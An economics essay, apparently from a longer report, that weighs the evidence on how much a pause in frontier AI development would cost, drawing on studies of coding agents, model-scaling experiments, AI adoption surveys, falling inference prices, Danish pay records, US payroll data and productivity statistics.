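
A simple example shows how so much of a gain can be lost. A team writes ten new features a week and can review 14 and test 12. AI then triples the writing to 30 features, but the team can still test and release only 12. Writing has risen by 200 percent and releases by 20 percent. If customers care about only one of the two extra features, their gain is closer to 10 percent.

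Real limits are softer than this, because a programmer who saves time on writing can help with testing. Demirer and colleagues use a formula that allows for limits of different strength. Suppose a stage receives G times as much work as before while the human effort at that stage stays the same. Its output is then multiplied by

[θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is the weight of the incoming work in the stage's output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more incoming work can make up for missing human effort. A σ near zero gives the hard limits in the example, while a σ above 1 would mean that plentiful code could largely replace review. The economists fitted the formula to the autocomplete results and got θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3.

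With these values, a 228 percent increase in lines of code becomes 54 percent at the next stage, then 30, 19, 13 and finally 9 percent for releases, close to the measured pattern. Even if AI wrote an unlimited amount of code, the same formula would increase releases by only about 9 percent, so a tool that only writes code faster has almost no further benefit. The agents of 2025 did better because they also helped at later stages, for instance by preparing pull requests.

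The formula has only two adjustable values, and it assumes that people do not move their time to the stages that need it. The release figures are the least certain in the table because many programmers never publish a release, so the estimates rest on far fewer people than the others. Of the three agent products, only Claude Code had a clear effect on releases, at 29 percent. The effects of the other two were close to zero. People may also adopt new tools just as they start a busy period. Users of Docker, a programming tool without AI, made 23 percent more commits after adopting it, so part of the AI effect could come from this timing.

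Demirer and colleagues used app store data to check whether people use the additional software. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79 to 86 percent. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat.

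Either the additional apps are worse or people have no attention to spare for them, and the figures don't show which. Much professional programming also goes into companies' internal software or improvements to existing apps, neither of which would add to the use of new apps. The flat totals are therefore good evidence against a boom in popular new apps, but weak evidence that AI in programming has had no value.

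### What better models added, and what a pause would delay

METR's original programmers went from a 19 percent slowdown to an apparent 18 percent time saving within about a year. Better models are an obvious explanation, but the programmers also had more practice and better software around the models. Becker and colleagues had pointed out that better instructions and surrounding software might speed people up even with early-2025 models. Such gains would continue during a pause.

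Demirer and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of the models from other causes. They looked at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on commits fell and leveled off over the following months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early adopters of autocomplete tools, which had nearly the same underlying model throughout, saw no similar rise. If practice were the main cause of the rise, both groups should have improved gradually.

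He and colleagues found no similar jump at their company. After three model releases, including Opus 4.5, AI users did not pull further ahead of employees who worked without AI. But only 36 people were working without it by the last release, and any improvement that reached everybody at once would not show up in the comparison. The evidence from Claude Code is therefore stronger, and it supports the view that a pause would hold back real gains in programming. But that jump was in commits, and nobody has yet shown a matching one in releases or use.

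AI companies' own figures have the same limitation. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies a researcher's total output at least doubled, assuming each line of code is as useful and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the 47 percent increase in code in METR's first trial is a reason to doubt that assumption.

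Epoch AI, a research group, studied the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by asking AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By these estimates, one person's output would have taken more than 24 hours on a small but growing share of working days. This measures the work saved better than counting lines of code does, but it doesn't measure what the work was worth.

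The choice of measure can affect the estimated cost of a pause more than the precision of any one study does. According to Peng and colleagues, Americans in computer and mathematical occupations earned about 2 percent of GDP in 2021. Suppose a pause delayed a new generation of tools as useful as the supervised agents of 2025. If the value of these workers' output rises in line with releases, by 20 percent, the country loses about 0.4 percent of GDP for each year without the new tools. If it rises in line with commits, by 109 percent, the loss is about 2.2 percent. An opponent of the pause who uses commits would get a cost estimate more than five times as high from the same study.

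Firms could also remove some bottlenecks during a pause. The company that He and colleagues studied uses existing models to review code. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer advises firms to make teams smaller and move resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

The cost of a pause would then depend heavily on which stage the delayed models would have improved. In the example above, a model that wrote 60 features a week instead of 30 would leave the team's releases at 12, so the team would lose nothing by waiting for it. A model that could take over testing would raise releases to 14, the most the reviewers could handle. A model that could both test and review would let the team release all 30, and a two-year wait for it would be expensive, provided customers wanted the extra features.

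## How much of the gain depends on newer models

The cost of a pause depends heavily on the frontier share, the part of AI's future gain that needs better models, and most productivity studies do not measure it. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) imagined that anyone could download Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, two leading models of September 2026, but nobody trained better ones, and asked how much lower economic growth would be over one year, five years or longer. In this scenario, companies could still fine-tune the models (adjust them with a little extra training), using perhaps a hundredth of the original computing power each year. They could also improve the software around the models, run data centers more efficiently and reorganize their work.

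Charlie_Guthmann raised this question on an online forum after finding no great analysis of it. Nobody can observe an economy in which AI development has paused, but there is evidence on how much newer models add and how far existing ones still have to spread.

### Experiments that vary the model

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali 2025) reports the most direct test so far. Merali, an economist at Yale, recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly online, through a screening that about 90 percent of applicants failed. They did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report or evaluating suppliers' contracts, which took 26 minutes on average. They earned $15 for acceptable work, or $30 if an experienced peer graded it highly. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 AI models or none.

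People with any of the models produced 81 percent more acceptable work per minute, measured by their base pay, than people without AI. Tasks took about 8 percent less time with a model released a year later, so a 15-minute task would take a little under 14 minutes. The yearly saving was 10.7 percent for analysis and writing. For tasks that required several steps with other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the saving was 4.8 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

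Merali attributes 56 percent of the yearly improvement to greater computing power in training and 44 percent to better methods. Merali found that models trained with ten times as much computing power cut task time by about 6 percent. Training compute grew about sixfold a year, so it contributed 4.8 percent a year, and Merali credits the rest of the 8.3 percent yearly gain to methods. If the split were reliable, it would help estimate the cost of rules that cap training runs but allow research into better methods. But the compute estimate could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.31), and the remainder includes anything else that improved over time, including users' own learning.

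Newer models did not improve the quality of people's work. Models trained with more computing power got higher grades when they did the analytical tasks alone, and the best averaged more than 6 out of 7. But people working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. People with the best models made the output worse by editing it, unlike Noy and Zhang's participants, who mostly handed in what ChatGPT wrote. Companies could therefore get better work from existing models during a pause by teaching staff when to leave a draft alone. In a real job, though, employees often know things that the model does not, so their edits may be more useful than they were in these tasks.

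The 8 percent figure may include people without AI, whom Merali coded as if they had a model from November 2022. If it does, part of it reflects the step from no AI to some AI, which a pause would not take away. But the experiment may understate what recent agents add, because participants had a plain text chatbot with limited access to tools. The rate also varies by profession. In the earlier *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali gave 300 professional translators the same kind of test and found that ten times as much training compute made them 12.3 percent faster, about twice the effect in the later experiment. The quality of their work also improved.

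### What the extrapolation implies

From the 2025 experiment Merali projects that AI could raise American productivity by about 20 percent over ten years. The projection multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9 percent), labor's share of the cost (57 percent) and the average productivity gain on those tasks (175 percent). The last number starts from the measured 81 percent and adds five years of progress, the midpoint of the decade:

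1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ − 1 ≈ 1.75

If models stopped improving, the same multiplication would give a gain of about 9 percent (0.199 × 0.57 × 0.813). Newer models therefore account for 54 percent of the projected gain.

That number is probably too high, because the method treats a rise in output per hour as a cost saving. A worker who produces 175 percent more per hour needs 64 percent less time for the same work, but the method counts this as a 175 percent saving, which is more than the task costs. Using time savings instead of productivity gains in the formula lowers the ten-year total from 20 percent to 7 percent and the share that depends on newer models from 54 percent to 30 percent. Firms may order more of the work once it is cheaper, in which case the right figures probably lie between the two sets.

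Both versions assume the 8 percent trend will continue for years, although it comes from 13 models and tasks of less than an hour. The projection also leaves out gains from faster scientific research, which Merali thinks could make the true total substantially larger.

### Professional tasks without a human partner

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on longer tasks. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, turned pieces of their own work into assignments that took an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, though they could sometimes recognize the model's work by its style.

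The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI's own models improved roughly linearly from GPT-4o in 2024 to GPT-5 in 2025. If the gains had been flattening out, the estimated cost of a pause would have been lower.

GPT-5 also improved without any new training. A prompt that told it to check its work and inspect the layout of its documents raised its success rate by 5 percentage points, and letting models reason for longer helped too. Companies could keep making such improvements during a pause.

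A higher score does not mean an equal gain in output, because the assignments came with complete instructions, while in most jobs part of the work is finding out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted tasks from the research group's own staff. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, so better models have room to add value, at least in research jobs like these.

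### How far existing models have spread

AI has yet to spread to most US businesses. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 percent had by late 2025. The bureau then began to ask about use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure to about 18 percent. Because that increase came from the new wording, joining the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

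Under the new wording, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share at 17.3 percent in November 2025 and 24.6 percent in early October 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) used the bureau's files to calculate a much higher average, 40.7 percent over recent surveys, for firms with at least 250 employees.

Other sources give much higher numbers because they cover different groups. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41 percent used generative AI for work in November 2025. A large firm can employ thousands of these users but counts only once in the Census figure. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That figure comes from Ramp, a spending management company whose customers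 are not a random sample of American firms.

Even firms that have adopted AI tend to use it lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 percent of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that most firms either don't use AI or don't use it very intensively. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69 percent of firms used AI but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

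Low use could mean that firms have not yet taken full advantage of existing models, or that the models are not good enough for the work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the first explanation. Workers use generative AI across many tasks and occupations, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. If some people find a model useful for a task and others who do very similar work never use it, the model's ability is probably not the main obstacle.

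Adoption might still slow during a pause. Some firms may have bought AI only because a new model could finally do what they needed. All of the growth in these surveys happened while models were improving quickly, and nobody has seen how fast AI spreads when they aren't improving.

### Which price cuts would survive a pause

Existing abilities are also getting cheaper, which could bring AI to more users. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The full analysis, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five tests of mathematics,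 science and games.

A pause could reduce this rate, because GPT-5.6 Luna is a new model rather than a cheaper way to run o3. A frontier pause, as defined here, would allow developers to train a model like it, since it need not be more capable than the best existing model, but a stricter rule against all large training runs might not. Regulators may also find it hard to allow cheaper models while preventing more capable ones, because many methods that make a small model cheap can make a large one more capable.

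How much of the price decline would continue during a pause depends on its causes. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used data from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, more slowly than Epoch AI found. To separate the causes, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, because competition between companies selling access to the same model keeps prices close to costs. After removing the fall in hardware prices, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold decline a year to better algorithms, and the rest to hardware and competition.

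Competition would continue during a pause and might intensify, since no company could escape it by releasing a better model. But competition can lower prices only until profit margins are gone. Hardware would also keep improving, unless a treaty restricted chips or investors stopped paying for data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and a pause would free some of the chips now used for training.

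Algorithms are the cause that a pause would be most likely to affect. Engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, but Gundlach and colleagues also count better training data and distillation as algorithmic improvements. In distillation, developers train a small model on a larger one's output. Whether work on training data and distillation continued would depend on the pause's rules, and it would be least likely to continue under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues.

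The price of each level of AI ability also falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye find that it falls by a factor of 75 a year at first and by a factor of 4.7 a year after two years. If no new levels arrived, the average would drift toward the slower rate. Even at that rate, AI use that costs $10 today would cost only about 45 cents after two years.

For many tasks, though, a lower price would change little. An AI cost of 30 cents is about 2 percent of the $15 Merali paid for a task, so removing it would save almost nothing. Cheaper AI matters more for agents that run for hours, and for the best models generally. Gundlach and colleagues find that running the best models of the day costs 3 to 18 times more each year, because the models are getting larger and reasoning for longer. During a pause, the best existing models would have time to become cheaper to run.

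Some of the progress credited to new models comes from this extra spending. Gundlach and colleagues find that scores on the science test rose only about half as fast when the cost of running the test stayed the same. Users could buy part of that improvement during a pause by letting existing models work longer. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* describes a limit to this. If a model can do a task at all, giving it more computing power at the time of use often seems more efficient than training it further. But further training also makes it possible to do tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of extra running time.

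### Years of unused gains, or abilities that do not exist yet

Supporters of a pause can point out that three quarters of American businesses did not report using AI in the latest survey, and that most of those using it at the start of 2026 used it for only a few business functions. Economies took years or decades to absorb electricity and computers. On this view, firms will need years to make good use of the models they can already buy, and would lose little by waiting for better ones.

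Opponents of a pause can accept all this and still think it would be very expensive. Wider use of existing tools brings more of the same kind of gain, such as faster reports and shorter support chats. Far larger gains might come from models that can manage a long project, carry out scientific research or do a whole job without supervision. As in programming, a model that removed the last bottleneck could be worth much more than the ones before it. No experiment can test this argument yet because such models do not exist.

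The disagreement is partly about the time horizon. In the first year after a new model appears, most firms have not adopted it, and most of the growth comes from the spread of models already released. Over a longer period, firms run out of places to introduce existing models, while newer ones could keep adding to the gain.

A rough calculation shows how this affects the frontier share. It assumes that people now use AI for 25 percent of the work it could help with, close to the Census figure for firms, and that this rises by 8 percentage points a year, the recent pace. It also assumes that existing models cut the time on work done with AI by 45 percent, equivalent to the 81 percent rise in output that Merali measured, and that each year of model progress cuts the remaining time by another 8 percent. The table gives the additional time saved, as a percentage of the time that all the work AI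 could help with would take without it.

| Years from now | Work done with AI | Saved by spreading existing models | Saved by newer models | Frontier share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3.6% | 1.5% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 65% | 17.9% | 12.2% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 0.48 |

The share of firms that use AI is a poor guide to the share of work done with it, but this has little effect on the frontier share, which barely changes when both the starting point and the yearly rise are halved.

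Two other assumptions affect the five-year frontier share much more. If the part of the yearly improvement that Merali assigns to better methods, about 3.5 percent, continues during a pause through better software and more skilled users, the share falls from 0.41 to 0.21. If half of the growth in adoption happens only because models keep improving, the share instead rises to 0.70.

For ordinary office work over five years, the evidence is therefore consistent with a frontier share of roughly 0.2 to 0.7. The loss from a delay is proportional to this share, so the estimated loss is 3.5 times as large at the top of the range as at the bottom. Someone who expects newer models to run laboratories or whole companies within a decade should use a share close to 1 and a much larger yearly gain from AI. These experiments do not rule out that outcome, because they tested only short tasks with models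 available at the time.

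## Danish employment records and the small effect on earnings

If AI saves workers time, someone should eventually benefit. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the most detailed search for that benefit in official pay records, found that using AI chatbots did not raise Danish workers' earnings or change their hours. Supporters of a pause would read too much into this result if they cited it as proof that waiting for better models costs little, as would opponents if they dismissed it as a study of old chatbots.

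### Two surveys and a pay register

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024, inviting 115,000 each time through Statistics Denmark, which can send surveys to a digital mailbox that every Dane has. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots can speed up some of the work: teachers, office clerks, software developers, legal staff, accountants, journalists, and people who work in marketing, human resources, financial advice, customer support or IT support. These occupations account for about a fifth of all hours and pay in Denmark. Most of the results come from the 2024 survey, which about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed. Humlum and Vestergaard used the 2023 survey mainly to identify early users.

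The economists linked each person's answers to monthly tax records of pay, hours and occupation through December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT. Employers report this information to the tax authorities, so it doesn't depend on how accurately people judge the time a chatbot saves them.

Only about a fifth of the people invited gave usable answers. To check whether respondents differed from those who didn't respond, the economists randomly varied the prize for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes attracted more people, but answers about chatbots were much the same across prize sizes.

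About 60 percent of respondents had used a chatbot at work. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided one and trained people to use it, 93 percent of workers had tried one and 28 percent used one every day. Where employers did none of this, the figures were 41 and 7 percent.

Three quarters of users said that chatbots saved them time. Humlum and Vestergaard converted users' answers about how much time they saved into a share of working hours. For example, they counted "15 to 60 minutes" per day of use as 37.5 minutes, so a person who gave that answer and used a chatbot one day a week saved 37.5 minutes out of 40 hours, or 1.6 percent. Users saved 3 percent on average. Marketing professionals saved 6.1 percent, software developers 5.6 percent and teachers 0.7 percent. Experiments found much larger savings, but on single tasks, and many of the Danish users used chatbots only occasionally.

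### Comparing users with non-users

Chatbot users earned about 4 percent more than similar non-users in the same occupation, or 9 percent more if their employer encouraged chatbots. But they already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots raised their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this to the 1980s, when people who used computers at work also had higher pay, largely because they were already better-paid workers.

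To separate the effect of chatbots from such existing differences, they used the difference-in-differences method:

1. They compared users with non-users in the same occupation, adjusting for age, gender and work experience. The non-users all had employers who did not encourage chatbots.
2. They measured the pay gap between the groups in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.
3. They measured the gap again in every later month and subtracted the November 2022 gap.

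If chatbot users earned 9 percent more than non-users in November 2022 and 10 percent more two years later, the estimated effect would be about 1 percent. This is the effect of chatbots only if both groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without them. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, so the economists also made estimates that adjust for this difference.

Neither set of estimates shows an effect on pay. The month-by-month estimates rule out an average change of more than 3 percent, and the trend-adjusted estimates rule out one of more than 2 percent. The results for hours and hourly wages are also close to zero. The 2025 version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025), gave a bound of 1 percent, which people may still quote. The trend-adjusted bound in the new version allows a gain or loss twice as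 large.

Even the 2 percent bound may be too tight. The trend adjustment uses the whole period, including the two years after ChatGPT's release, so it can remove part of an effect that builds up gradually. Humlum and Vestergaard point this out for users' tendency to change occupation, where the adjusted estimates are much smaller than the month-by-month ones. The same could happen with earnings if chatbots raised pay slowly, so 3 percent is the safer bound.

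Because an average near zero could hide large gains for a few people, the economists looked separately at daily users, people who had started by 2023, people who said they saved more than an hour per day of use, and people whose employers provided both training and a chatbot. None of these groups had a detectable change in earnings. Neither did any of the 11 occupations, although the estimates for single occupations are imprecise. The result was similar for teachers, whose pay mostly follows central agreements, and for software developers, who mostly negotiate with their employers, so rigid pay scales do not fully explain it. About 98 percent of users said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

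However, chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, especially IT support or office work. The pay of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' pay. This difference doesn't measure the effect of chatbots, because the comparison group includes everyone who stayed in their occupation, and people often change occupation for better pay. Newcomers may also use chatbots because they are new to the work.

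### Why output can rise while pay does not

Employers raise pay when productivity rises mainly because they compete for workers. If an accountant becomes more valuable to every firm, her employer has to pay her more or risk losing her. But if she is faster only because of a chatbot that any other accountant could use, her bargaining position may not improve. Her employer can then keep the gain as profit, at least until competitors use the same tool to cut their prices.

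Humlum and Vestergaard still find the result surprising for people who started using chatbots on their own, since standard theory predicts that workers keep gains their employer did not pay for. They suggest that employers may be reluctant to reward workers for using a tool the company has not endorsed, or that workers accept easier work instead of a raise. Workers may also overestimate the time they save, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

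Employment records might show little of a real gain in output. For example, an office clerk earns $50,000 a year, saves 3 percent of her time with a chatbot and spends it on equally valuable work. Her output rises by about 3 percent, or $1,500 a year. According to Fortune, the 2025 version of the Danish study found that only 3 to 7 percent of productivity gains reached workers' pay. If 5 percent of the clerk's gain reaches her pay, she gets an extra $75 a year, a raise of 0.15 percent. Her recorded hours stay the same because she is still at work. A study that can detect only changes above 2 percent, which is $1,000 of her pay, would find no effect on her pay or hours.

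The change in pay is the gain in output multiplied by the share of the gain that reaches the worker. The table shows this calculation for the average user and for a daily user who saves 90 minutes of an eight-hour day. The economists used 90 minutes for savings of more than an hour.

| Worker | Gain in output | Share reaching pay | Change in pay | Visible in the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | 3% | 5% | 0.15% | No |
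| Average user | 3% | 50% | 1.5% | No |
| Average user | 3% | 100% | 3% | Barely |
| Heavy user | 23% | 5% | 1.2% | No |
| Heavy user | 23% | 50% | 11.5% | Very likely |

For the average user, the null result is compatible with almost any division of the gain between worker and employer. The result is more informative about heavy users. If they produced 23 percent more and received half of the value, their pay would have risen by more than 11 percent, and the economists would probably have noticed. Either these users gained much less than they thought, which would mean that chatbots added little to output, or they received very little of the gain, in which case chatbots may have added a lot. Pay records cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct.

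About 85 percent of workers who saved time with AI spent some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took longer breaks or more leisure. But not all of the other work increased output. AI created new tasks for some users, and about a third of these were checking what it produced or making sure that people used it properly. Some teachers, including some who had never used a chatbot, had to deal with homework that students had written with AI.

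Lower prices would not show up in this comparison. If chatbots make accounting cheaper, every customer benefits, whether or not they use a chatbot, so the gap between users and non-users stays the same. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that effects on non-users were small, since the 11 occupations kept a stable share of Danish pay and hours, and 99.5 percent of non-users reported no effect on their earnings. But these checks don't cover prices or the quality of services. The economists also could not look at firms' sales or profits, because their financial data ended in 2022. National productivity statistics are a better place to look for such gains because they measure output directly.

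Timing also limits the result. Many Danish workers negotiate pay once a year, so a gain from 2024 might not have reached them by December. The records also end before AI agents were in wide use. The coding agents that raised American programmers' releases by about 20 percent came into use in 2025.

### Young workers in American payroll records

Employers can also respond to AI by hiring fewer people, which would not necessarily change the pay of those who already have jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, using records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and runs through June 2026, a year and a half after the Danish data end. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect.

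They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed group has grown by about 4 percent since November 2022, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 percent. Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay changed little, as in Denmark, though the records leave out bonuses and stock.

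Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points. That could mean something else is hurting young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, and if so, this adjustment removes part of its real effect.

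The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national decline. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference.

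The number of young workers also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, including software development and marketing, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that this encouragement could account for at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment. This is good evidence that, up to 2024, adopting chatbots did not lead Danish firms to hire fewer young people.

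Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that comparing firms in this way can miss part of AI's effect. A firm that expects AI to do junior work soon may stop hiring before it uses AI, and would then count as a non-adopter with falling youth employment. Adoption is also hard to measure. The American gap widened considerably after 2024, when the Danish records end.

Studies from the other Nordic countries mostly find less change than the American one:

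- **Finland:** *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (2026) attributes employment trends to demographic shifts and finds no lasting differences in wage growth between more and less exposed jobs.
- **Norway, to March 2025:** Facius and Iacono, in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, find no robust evidence that AI displaced young workers. Iacono told Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) that entering exposed occupations may still become harder, and that it is "too early to tell".
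- **Norway, to February 2026:** Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps*, cover all private-sector employment. Since October 2022 it has grown by 0.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 percent in the least exposed.
- **Sweden:** Researchers writing in ProMarket conclude from population registers and 4.6 million job advertisements that AI has not reduced total employment but is changing who gets hired.

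Hernæs and Kostøl's data are the most useful of these for judging whether the Danish study ended too early. In Norway, at least, almost no gap had appeared 14 months later. The Swedish result is closer to the American one, so the difference is not just between the United States and the Nordic countries.

Even if AI did cause the whole American decline, the 19 percent would not measure a gain or loss in output. Firms that produce as much as before with fewer junior staff have become more productive, and the country gains if the people they did not hire find useful work elsewhere. If those people stay unemployed, the country loses what they would have produced. A frontier pause would not undo the decline, but it might keep newer models from making it worse. That would help young workers but could also delay a gain in productivity.

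### What the Danish result means for a pause

One could argue that a two-year pause in AI advances would cost little, because ChatGPT and its rivals were a huge advance in the AI available to office workers, and after two years even daily users had no measurable gain in pay.

The main problem with this argument is that it uses pay as a measure of output. The time savings are a better starting point. About 60 percent of workers in the 11 occupations had used chatbots, users saved an average of 3 percent of their time, and these occupations make up a fifth of Danish working hours:

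0.6 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.0036, or 0.36 percent of all hours worked

If workers used all of that time productively, Danish output would be roughly 0.36 percent higher. The true figure for these occupations may be lower, since people may overestimate the time they save, and the two largest groups, office clerks and teachers, saved less than average. The calculation also omits every other occupation and any improvement in quality. Still, it roughly indicates what Denmark would have missed in these jobs by the end of 2024 if chatbots had arrived two years late. A pause now would delay newer models rather than these chatbots, so this figure is not its cost.

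The study does not measure what agents or later models can do, as opponents of a pause point out, but it is relevant to any claim that a pause would soon cost workers large raises. People who used chatbots daily for up to two years did not get such raises, so anyone who expects the next models to bring them needs to explain what will be different. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, RFBerlin's summary of the study for general readers, describes it as an open question whether the gains will eventually reach pay.

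Delaying a new model can be costly even if firms take years to benefit from it. If firms need three years to raise output with a new model, one that arrives in 2029 instead of 2027 raises output in 2032 instead of 2030. The loss starts later but still lasts two years. The delay costs less only if firms can use the models they already have to do some of the slow work during the delay, such as training people and changing procedures. In late 2024, 57 percent of the Danish workers surveyed had employers who did not yet encourage them to use a chatbot.

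## US productivity statistics and the AI investment boom

Even if employers keep most of the gain from AI, as may have happened in Denmark, the extra output should eventually appear in national statistics. US output per hour is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but Federal Reserve economists think this mostly has other causes. Companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, which is part of the cost of AI. Both points would weaken an argument from opponents of a pause that it would put the prosperity shown by this growth and spending at risk.

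### The third quarter of 2026

Labor productivity in US nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest rise since the third quarter of 2020, when the economy was reopening after the first pandemic closures. The preliminary estimate had been 3.6 percent.

An annual rate is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. During the quarter itself, productivity rose by about 1.2 percent (1.049^¼ ≈ 1.012), compared with 0.9 percent in the preliminary estimate. Revising the level of productivity up by 0.3 percent therefore added 1.3 percentage points to the headline rate. One quarter's rate is weak evidence about AI because annualizing also magnifies small errors and the effect of a few large sales falling in September instead of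 October.

US productivity was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, up from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of 2.1 percent. The 0.3-point revision is nearly as large as the 0.36 percent that chatbots might have added to Danish output over two years, so a gain of that size could easily go unnoticed in the US figures. The figures are much better evidence against a large effect, such as AI already adding several points a year to growth, because productivity growth from all causes was only 2.4 percent.

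Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour is therefore about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the older rate (1.023^6.75 ÷ 1.015^6.75 ≈ 1.05). Crediting this whole gain to AI, which would mean the technology is already worth well over a trillion dollars a year, would probably overstate its effect. The faster growth began almost three years before ChatGPT came out, and the 2007–2019 rate was unusually low compared with the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

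Workers have received little of the latest productivity gain. Hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent after inflation over the past year, and labor's share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. These figures are consistent with employers keeping the gains from AI, but also with employers keeping gains from any other source.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) also found that output and jobs data show limited signs of a broad transformation, although financial markets respond strongly to news about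 AI.

Average productivity can also rise because the mix of workers changes. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from less productive sectors such as farming and construction, and that a sharp fall in temporary employment has had a similar effect. Suppose nine workers each produce $60 of output an hour and a tenth produces $20. The average is $56. If the tenth worker leaves, the average rises 7 percent to $60, even though nobody works faster and total output falls.

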